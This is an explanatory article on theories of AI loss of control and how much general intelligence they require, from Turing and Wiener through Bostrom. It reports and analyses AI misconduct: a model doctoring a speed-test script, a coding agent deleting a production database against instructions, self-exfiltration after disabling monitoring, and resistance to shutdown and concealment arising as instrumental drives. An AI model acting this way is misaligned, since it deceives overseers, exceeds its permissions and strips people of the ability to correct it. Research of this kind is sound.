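# Loss of control in theories of catastrophic AI risk, and whether it depends on general intelligence

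## What "loss of control" and "general intelligence" mean

In AI risk, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Many theories of how AI could cause a catastrophe depend on this happening. The computing pioneers Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good raised the worry in the 1950s and 1960s, and lawmakers and policymakers took it up in the 2020s. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI must report. The European Union and an international panel of scientists have also written definitions of it.

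Most versions of the theory involve a very capable machine. Some writers assume it would have to be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that at least matches people across roughly all cognitive tasks, or something well beyond that. Others think a system with a few dangerous abilities would be enough, or a mediocre one that people had given enough authority. The disagreement is hard to follow because writers use both terms in different senses. "Loss of control" can mean the end of human self-government or a chatbot ignoring its instructions, and "general" has at least four meanings, the weakest of which already applies to commercial products.

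### Two official definitions

Governments initiated the *International AI Safety Report* at a 2023 summit, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Its first full edition (2025) says that control is lost when general-purpose AI, whether a single system or several, ends up "outside of anyone's control" and people have "no clear path to regaining control". Many later writers start from this definition. "General-purpose" here means able to do a variety of tasks, as ChatGPT can.

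The European Commission published a definition of loss of control in July 2025, in the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The term covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

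The EU and Safety Report definitions sound alike but cover different cases. Suppose a programmer asks a model to make a slow program run faster, and a test script measures the speed. The model edits the script to report a good time and leaves the program as slow as before. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that a user whose AI cheats on a test arguably cannot "reliably direct" it, so the EU wording already covers things that happen today. The Safety Report's wording does not cover this case, because once the programmer notices, they can easily regain control by closing the session and restoring the script. Stix and colleagues treat a more serious case the same way, in which a coding AI wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing.

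The drafters of the Code probably didn't intend its definition of loss of control to cover cheating on tests. The Code's rules of interpretation require readers to consider the probability and severity of every listed risk, and a "systemic" risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Irreversibility counts towards a risk being systemic but isn't required. A regulator who read the whole chapter would struggle to classify one doctored speed test as a systemic risk. But people quote the one-line definition without its appendices, and the term is used loosely elsewhere too. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner, interviewed for the paper, who called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The paper also accepts that a chatbot circumventing a guardrail is technically an instance.

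Stix and colleagues pointed out that the Safety Report's 2025 definition left it unclear whether people would have "no clear path" to regaining control if they could do so only by shutting down half the internet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the phrase in the summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but their chapter on the subject says that regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Under that wording, a scenario counts as loss of control even if recovery is possible, as long as it would be extremely costly. They also distinguished such scenarios from current cases of AI misbehaving, and judged that no system they had examined could bring one about.

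### Degrees of severity and persistence

With meanings this far apart, several groups have tried treating loss of control as a scale. Stix and colleagues place events on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly; persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They then mark off three regions:

- *Deviation*: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain. The doctored speed test belongs here.
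- *Bounded loss of control*: great damage or suffering, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control*: maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

They drew the lines by the dollar value of the damage. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, an inflation-adjusted version of a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to identify national-level events. Extinction corresponds to around $550 trillion. They reviewed 130 works and found twelve scenarios concrete enough to put a dollar figure on.

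The scheme is useful mainly for its vocabulary. Stix and colleagues lacked data, so they used the same dollar estimate for a scenario's severity and its persistence. Every point on their chart therefore falls on the diagonal, which leaves out important cases where one is high and the other low. An AI that copied itself onto thousands of poorly secured computers and did little there would be very persistent but barely harmful. An AI that crashed a power grid for a week in winter might kill many people and be gone by spring. Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment, meaning humanity's loss of its ability to shape its own future, whether or not people survive, as too uncertain to handle. Their strict category therefore has no obvious place for a world in which everyone survives but humans no longer make the decisions.

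Other writers treat permanence and harm separately. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of the Safety Report, states that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is "not necessarily catastrophic". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". The outcomes it describes for the "impossible" cases include dystopias, the complete marginalisation of humanity and extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a warning scale whose top level, 5, combines broken control mechanisms, failed corrective measures and large-scale harm. The institute expects control to be lost gradually rather than at a single moment.

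That last expectation departs from the founding literature, which, according to *Signals in the Noise*, treated loss of control as a threshold, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. If loss of control is instead a matter of degree, a model that cheats is a mild case of a problem that could later become severe. On the threshold view, the cheating may be no evidence about whether people could control a much more capable system, since a system that can prevent people from correcting it differs in kind from one that merely annoys them.

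### Active and passive loss, misalignment, agents

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes *active* loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. A model that disables its monitoring software and copies itself to an outside server would be an active case. A passive case might be a country whose courts, banks and ministries all rely on AI recommendations that officials could in principle refuse but never do, because none of the remaining staff could do the work unaided. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes concerns along the same range, from a system rapidly exfiltrating itself to gradual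 human disempowerment.

The 2026 edition covers only the active kind in its chapter on loss of control and moves part of the passive kind to a discussion of human autonomy. The narrower scope is defensible because the two kinds need different remedies, but it makes loss of control look more like a contest between people and AI than it has to be. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption can be sufficient by itself. On this account, control includes deciding what one wants as well as getting it. People whose wishes were formed by the systems that fulfil them would then have lost some control, even if they got everything they asked for. Neither official definition mentions this kind of loss.

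Active loss of control usually starts from *misalignment*, in which a system pursues objectives other than those its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Developers may specify the goal badly, so that the system optimises a stand-in for what they wanted. For example, feedback from human evaluators can make a model better at convincing them without making it more accurate. The system may also draw the wrong lesson from training even when the goal is specified well. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and navigated skilfully to the old spot.

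The coin experiment shows that misalignment requires little generality, since the system could play only one game. It had no means of noticing that someone might correct it, let alone of preventing the correction. Loss of control does not strictly require misalignment either. Stix and colleagues allow for "pure malfunctions", failures in a system with no misaligned goal, which could do as much damage if the system had enough access when it broke.

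An *agent* is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps in pursuit of a goal, using tools and working with little human oversight. Agency matters to most active scenarios because resisting correction takes a sequence of actions. A program that answers one question and stops has little opportunity to resist, whatever its objectives. A system's opportunities also depend on its *affordances*, the tools, access and resources through which it can affect the world. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with access to a cloud computing account may run on the same underlying model, but only the agent could rent another computer.

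### How capable the AI must be

Published definitions of loss of control differ in how capable the AI must be, and Stix and colleagues list this among the main differences they found. Some researchers write as if the danger begins once AI is more intelligent than humans, and some explicitly mention superintelligence. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, refers to "advanced AI systems such as AGI". A RAND report on emergency preparedness requires the AI to be autonomous and general-purpose, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets no minimum ability, since one of its clauses covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

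Russell's formula leaves open whether loss of control requires general intelligence, but the answer then depends on what "sufficiently" means. The official definitions partly settle the question through their scope. The Safety Report's definition covers "general-purpose AI systems", and the Code applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most advanced ones. Under either text, a narrow system, one that performs well in a single domain or a few, cannot cause loss of control, whatever it does. This exclusion follows from the scope of the two documents and is not a finding about narrow systems.

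Bengio and colleagues also use "general-purpose" broadly enough to include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt such models to several tasks in biology. Few people would call AlphaFold generally intelligent. Bengio and colleagues list seven abilities that loss of control might require: acting as an agent, deception, inferring what people believe, awareness of one's own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and replicating autonomously. The list does not include generality. Experts disagree about which combination of these abilities would be enough, and at what level. Whether a system could have all seven without being generally intelligent is close to the centre of the dispute.

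### Four meanings of "general"

The weakest sense of general intelligence is *breadth*, the ability to do many different tasks. Language models have had it for years. A broad system may still have learned each task from training examples and not be very good at others.

*Learning* is the ability to pick up tasks that the system's makers never prepared it for. The Code lists the capability to "adaptively learn new tasks" as a potential source of systemic risk, separately from autonomy and long-range planning. This sense may matter more than breadth for loss of control, because people trying to regain control would presumably do things the system had not encountered before.

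AGI usually means *parity* with humans. Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The breadth of this definition makes it demanding. Leading models at the end of 2025 could answer expert questions in mathematics and still miscount the objects in a picture. A system with such uneven abilities can fall short of parity for years because of its weakest areas, while far exceeding people in its strongest.

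*Superiority* everywhere is superintelligence, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Confusing these meanings of "general intelligence" produces bad arguments that overstate or understate the risk. For example, someone may show that a superintelligence would be impossible to control, then apply that conclusion to a system that is merely broad. Others may conclude that there is nothing to worry about because parity with humans is far off, even though the danger in question requires only a broad system that can learn.

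#### A formula for generality

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Intelligence, for them, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turned the phrase into a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has observed and done so far.
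- μ is an environment: anything a computer could simulate that takes in actions and gives back observations and rewards. A maze qualifies, and so does a chess opponent.
- E is the set of all such environments, with the rewards scaled so that no environment pays out more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed reference computer.
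- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

To score highly, an agent must do well in almost all environments, especially simple ones. The agent isn't told in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn, and the formula therefore combines breadth and learning in one score. It does not refer to human performance. If a chess opponent takes 1,000 bits to describe, flawless play against that opponent adds at most 2^(−1000) to an engine's score, which is negligible. A slow learner that does passably on thousands of trivial puzzles would score far higher.

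Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. The score also depends on the choice of reference computer. A more serious problem for theories of loss of control is that the formula measures how general a system is, not how dangerous it is. The environments in which an AI could do harm, such as a bank's network or a virology laboratory, are complicated, so each has almost no weight in the sum. An agent could therefore have a very low score and still perform extremely well in the one environment where it could do harm.

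#### Levels of AGI

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a more practical approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system separately on performance and on breadth. Performance runs from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). Breadth is either narrow or general, and general includes the ability to learn new skills. A separate scale covers autonomy, from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Three systems come out like this:

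| System | Performance | Breadth | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Superhuman | Narrow | Tool, or collaborator for a player in training |
| Coding agent | Competent or better at much software work, poor at some easy tasks | Narrow as a product, general in its underlying model | Collaborator to agent, depending on its permissions |
| Hypothetical AGI | Competent or better at most cognitive tasks | General | Whatever its operators allow |

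The chess engine is the standard example of superhuman ability that isn't dangerous. It beats every human but can't affect anything except the board. The coding agent is harder to place on the grid. Its makers sell it for one kind of work, but its underlying model can also write a persuasive email or explain how a bank transfer works, so no single performance rating describes it. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "emerging" in the general column, but they left the benchmark needed to classify newer systems to later work.

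The scheme's most useful feature for this report is probably its separate scale for autonomy. A trading program that buys and sells without anyone's approval is narrow but highly autonomous. An AGI that only answered questions would have little autonomy. Morris and colleagues expected generality and autonomy to rise together, with full autonomy coming only with general systems at the virtuoso level or above. But companies already sell agents that work with little supervision, including some that fail at basic steps.

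### Three questions for every argument

Each theory of loss of control makes claims about generality at up to three points, and the answers can differ.

To act against human control, an AI needs an objective that correction would frustrate and some way of acting on that conflict. The coin-seeking program shows that the wrong objective can arise in a very narrow system, but it is less clear whether a system that narrow could also come to treat its operators as an obstacle.

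A system might need general intelligence to escape human control and stay out of it. Trying to escape is easy, but succeeding means defeating whatever people do in response, and they can cut the power, trace the payments, change the passwords, or pass a law. A system good at one thing might succeed at first and then lose to a countermeasure from outside its domain. But it might not need to withstand further countermeasures if its first actions did enough damage, or if people had already given it the access it would otherwise have had to seize.

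Whether losing control of a system without general intelligence would be catastrophic depends a good deal on where the system is operating. Bengio and colleagues list the criticality of an AI's surroundings, meaning the importance of the processes it affects, among the factors that determine severity, along with its access and permissions. A narrow program that runs part of an electricity grid could do more harm than a far more general one that writes advertising copy.

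The first question does not apply to passive loss of control, because no AI acts against anyone. The second becomes whether people who have handed decisions over to AI would still have the skill and the institutions to take them back.

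## The first warnings, from Turing to Good (1951–1965)

Early writers gave two reasons why machines might escape human control, and only the first depends on general intelligence. Alan Turing and I. J. Good expected machines to escape control because they would become far more intelligent than people. Norbert Wiener thought a machine could get out of hand while still less intelligent than its operators, if it worked too fast for them and did exactly what they had told it to do.

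### Machines that outstrip the human intellect

Around 1951, Turing gave a talk in Manchester called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He imagined a machine that would learn from a teacher, much as a child does. He argued that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people, because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", a possibility that Samuel Butler had raised in his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

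Turing did not explain why the machines would want control or how they would get it. In a 1951 BBC radio talk, he said people might keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though he thought our species would still feel greatly humbled. If the danger came at all, he expected it within the next thousand years.

Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes, supplied a mechanism. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Its successor could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first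 such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition is very general, but his argument uses only a small part of it. To start the explosion, a machine only has to surpass people at designing machines, even if it is hopeless at diplomacy or poetry. Designing better AI may take broad abilities, such as judging which research questions are worth asking, but that is a further claim about the work and doesn't follow from the definition.

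The explosion also depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Good did not settle. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into two years. If each takes twice as long, the first ten will take 1,023 years.

Good treated control as a proviso. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, quoted in James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". Nick Bostrom later developed the idea into a full argument for why a superintelligence might be impossible to control.

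Good thought a machine could have a purpose without a humanlike mind. Some people objected that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. Good (1962) answered that homing missiles behave as if they had motives. A homing missile has one narrow function, so on Good's account a machine can pursue a goal without general intelligence. In his view, superior intelligence is what would put a machine beyond human control.

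### Machines that are fast and literal

Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. He wrote that machines often outperform people at particular tasks "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence". If they work fast enough, human criticism comes too late, just as a driver may see a wall but hit it before braking.

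Wiener's main examples were programs that played checkers. The simplest kind scores each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces won and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also goes back over past games and adjusts the weights to best match the games it won. Wiener reported that learning programs could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, although they were clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that they "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

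This is a weak sense of losing control, since the programmer could still switch off the computer. Wiener worried about what would happen if similar programs ran something more important than a board game. He thought it likely that learning machines would one day decide when to launch missiles. Humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train such a machine on them, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" while destroying the country.

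Wiener compared this to old stories about magic that grants wishes too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an unpublished 1949 newspaper article in which Wiener had already used the story to warn that machines would do what people asked for, not what they should have asked for. In current terms, this is misalignment caused by a badly specified goal.

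A machine that follows instructions literally would do little harm if people could always stop it in time. Turing's remedy was to cut the power, but Wiener pointed out that people also need to know when to cut it. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because he can't sense where his limbs are. Similarly, an operator with a working off switch can't use it in time if the relevant information arrives too late.

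Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt before finding out that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner learns of the damage too late, even though events unfold over months and the factory does not learn anything. Learning makes a machine's strategy harder to foresee, but a fixed program with a bad goal can do the same kind of harm.

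None of these machines resists correction. Wiener did consider that possibility, in a passage about slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. He wrote that machines would come closer to dominance as they came to operate at a higher psychological level. Wiener therefore also held a version of Turing's view, but he supported it only with an analogy, and his argument from speed and literalness does not depend on it.

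### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, and except when it malfunctions, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

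Samuel's own research makes the second of these claims less reassuring for someone trying to control a machine, because it shows that behaviour can follow from a program without anyone being able to predict it. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* had reported that a computer could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours. Samuel gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without knowing how much weight each one deserved. The final weights followed from what he had put in, but he could not have written them down beforehand.

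Samuel's refutation mostly doesn't address Wiener's argument about machines' speed and literalness. Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by carrying out his instructions, which doesn't require a will. Samuel's claim that a machine has only the purposes people give it therefore supports this part of Wiener's case. Samuel also doesn't show in this passage that people could interrupt a fast machine in time.

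Samuel's argument works better against the slavery analogy and against Turing. If machines have no purposes of their own, they have no obvious reason to take control. But "subsidiary intentions" could give them one. A machine instructed to win a war might derive the aim of protecting its communications, including from an operator who wanted to call off the attack. That would be an instrumental goal, which the machine pursues because it helps achieve another goal, and the programmer might never have thought of it. Machine learning has also weakened the claim that programmers specify a machine's intentions in advance. The program that learned to run to the coin's old position had a goal that none of its developers had specified, which Samuel would presumably have had to call a malfunction.

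Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About twenty years later, in comments on *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, an earlier and more optimistic paper by Wiener, Samuel still referred to Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Wiener's paper appeared on 6 May 1960. Exactly fifty years later, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. This "flash crash" is a useful test of his argument because fast, narrow programs did much of the trading. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that September as *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

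The main share indices were already down by more than 4% that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts had changed hands in that minute, its target for the next would be about 900. If panic then raised the volume to 50,000, the target would rise to 4,500, however far the price had fallen.

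Volume rose largely because high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The sell program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-Mini lost more than 5%.

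At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. Individual shares took longer to recover because many firms' automatic systems had stopped trading, leaving few buyers. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices more than 60% above or below those of moments earlier, some at a penny or less a share and others at up to $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the indices closed about 3% down on the day. The exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body cancelled the most extreme trades.

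The exchange's owner objected to this account's emphasis on the one large sell program, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulation that had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Human wrongdoing may therefore have played a larger part than the regulators first thought, but that does not change how fast the programs acted or how the market recovered.

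The crash supports Wiener's warnings about the speed of machines and how literally they follow instructions. The investor presumably cared about the price, but the instruction left it out. Four and a half minutes was too short for anyone to work out what was happening, and regulators took almost five months to explain it. The official account doesn't describe the sell program as learning, and no program involved had anything like general intelligence.

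Yet people regained control within minutes, for reasons missing from Wiener's argument. He had written that avoiding disaster required human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. The exchange's safeguard could work without anyone understanding the crash, because its designers had foreseen that falling prices might set off more selling and had installed a program fast enough to interrupt it. No program tried to get round the pause, and the exchange had authority over every trade in the contract. Nobody had to stop the original sell program, which ran until about 2:51 p.m. but did little harm once buyers had returned. Afterwards the exchanges could reverse some of the damage by cancelling trades.

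A missile system might offer none of these advantages. Wiener warned about actions "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to intervene before the machine has finished. The flash crash was fast but largely reversible. A narrow, literal program could cause a catastrophe even if it were out of control only briefly, provided that it controlled a system whose actions nobody could undo. A learning program would be more dangerous in that position than a fixed one, because it might fail in a way that nobody had safeguarded against.

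### Control as setting and achieving goals

Cybernetics still influences how some researchers think about AI. Barrett and colleagues use a method from safety engineering in which a system is out of control once it leaves its safe limits. By this definition, accidents can happen even when every component behaves as intended, as most of the trading programs probably did in the 2010 flash crash.

Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell take a broader approach in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. The goals must require some action, so nobody controls the sunrise, and a lottery winner is not in control because luck is not reliable. The definition applies to a person, a company or humanity as a whole, and has four requirements:

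- *Goal-setting.* Whoever is in control must be able to choose goals, and to change them when circumstances change.
- *A working control loop.* They must keep sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Wiener's ataxia patient cannot do the first of these. In the flash crash people were too slow at all three, and the automatic pause did the job for them.
- *Requisite variety.* They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way of their goals.
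- *Aligned sub-goals.* Lower-level goals must serve the higher-level ones. Selling 9% of the volume at any price was a poor sub-goal for an investor trying to protect the value of a portfolio.

The third requirement comes from the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in 1956. In a simple version, a controller faces D kinds of disturbance and has R possible responses, and each response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance. The controller cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With twelve disturbances and three responses, there will be at least four possible outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, the controller needs at least twelve responses.

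Generality matters here, although Ashby's law does not involve intelligence. A narrow system can usually disturb its surroundings in only a few ways, and people can prepare a response to each, as the exchange had prepared for runaway selling. A general system could produce disturbances that nobody had prepared for. Narrow systems can still overwhelm people through the sheer number of disturbances they produce. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions, both produced with AI.

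Chin and colleagues conclude that AI "far below the level of superintelligence" can cause people to lose control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. Their examples include an Air Canada chatbot that gave discounts against company policy, and AI agents that accidentally shut down some of Amazon's cloud services. The conclusion is hard to deny on their definition, partly because the definition doesn't require the loss to be harmful or permanent. For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't by itself show that weak AI could cause a catastrophe.

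The paper does help to separate the two, by arguing that control is relative to who has it and at what level, and that losing it at a low level need not mean losing it higher up. An airline that has to honour an unwanted discount offered by its chatbot has lost control of one conversation, but it can still replace the chatbot. In May 2010 traders and exchanges lost control of prices for some minutes, but regulators kept control of the rules and within weeks introduced new trading pauses for individual shares.

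In most theories of AI risk, a loss of control is catastrophic when humanity as a whole can no longer change its goals or correct the systems that serve them. Wiener's war machine could cause this in one step by killing the people who might have corrected it. Chatbots and trading programs could cause it only if many small losses of control added up to a large one. Chin and colleagues discuss how AI might gradually erode humanity's control, but their definition does not show that small losses add up in this way. Showing that takes a separate argument, and theories of gradual disempowerment are attempts at one.

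## The argument from superintelligence (2008–2014)

Turing and Good expected highly intelligent machines to escape human control, but said little about why a machine would try. Three writers supplied reasons between 2008 and 2014: the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Nick Bostrom. Most later debate concerns the version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which has five main premises:

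1. *Orthogonality.* A system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.
2. *Instrumental convergence.* Most final goals give a capable system reasons to stay switched on, keep its goals and gather resources.
3. *Rapid self-improvement.* Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, its abilities could pass human level and keep rising too quickly for people to react.
4. *Concealment.* A misaligned system would cooperate with people for as long as it was weak.
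5. *Decisive strategic advantage.* The leading system could get far enough ahead to dominate the world.

The argument ends with a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but it may not have to start with one. Its premises require different amounts of generality, and a system could become more general as it develops.

### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that a system pursues for its own sake. Many people expect a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind, but on this view a superintelligence could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, and a search for good plans can serve any end.

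One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out how it ought to behave. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would tend towards ethical behaviour. Bostrom replied that an agent could plan superbly and still lack what it needs to grasp moral facts or be moved by them. He used the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. The man would schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a headache on the Monday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning to satisfy it.

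The thesis is easy to defend because it concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones developers will build. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the chapter that appeared as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), warned against what he called the fallacy of the giant cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. Arguing that AI will wipe out humanity because it could is the same mistake.

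Yudkowsky thought developers could give a machine a bad goal by accident. In 2001 the researcher Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces and voices, and then making human happiness their goal. Yudkowsky pointed out that the recogniser might respond just as strongly to tiny pictures of smiling faces, which a powerful enough machine could mass-produce.

None of this requires general intelligence. Bostrom's caveats concern systems that are too simple, such as a very unintelligent one that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal.

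### Why a chess robot might resist being switched off

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, was a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other people's machines. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

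Omohundro based his general argument on a result from economics, the expected utility theorem. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay for one trip after another and end up where it started, with less money. According to the theorem, an agent that can't be exploited in this way must behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would look for such inconsistencies in itself and remove them. It would then protect its utility function, since a future version with different goals would work against its present goals.

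Bostrom relied less on perfect consistency. He noted that an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone able to exploit it loses little by being somewhat incoherent, and saves effort. He also disliked the word "drive", because people have good reasons to file their tax returns without feeling any urge to. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

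- *Self-preservation.* An agent that still exists later can keep working towards its goal.
- *Goal-content integrity.* An agent whose goals someone has changed will probably stop working towards the old ones.
- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions.
- *Technological perfection.* Better methods turn the same inputs into more of what the agent is after.
- *Resource acquisition.* Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

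A modest goal doesn't necessarily remove these incentives. An agent told to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then go on gathering resources to check its count, since each check slightly raises the probability that it succeeded. Bostrom added that this holds only if the agent has nothing better to do and gathering more resources doesn't interfere with anything else it values. He also noted that an agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence, and one that can't easily acquire resources may not find more of them worth the effort.

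These reasons exist whether or not a system can recognise them, but recognising them takes some generality. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program can't pursue its goal outside its search space. This is correct about ordinary chess engines, which look ahead only through positions on a board and so never consider someone pulling out the plug. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) still calls the logic simple enough for Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew, but following it requires knowing what a plug is, as the nephew does and a chess engine doesn't. Omohundro's robot has a narrow goal but fairly broad abilities, including some ability to model the effects of its own actions. For this premise, a system has to understand enough of the world to represent itself, its operators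 and the off switch, which is much less than matching people at everything. Researchers have since tried to prove mathematically when such incentives arise.

### How fast improvement could run

*Superintelligence* expresses the speed of self-improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. After a point that Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself rather than from people, so each gain in intelligence also increases the effort available for the next.

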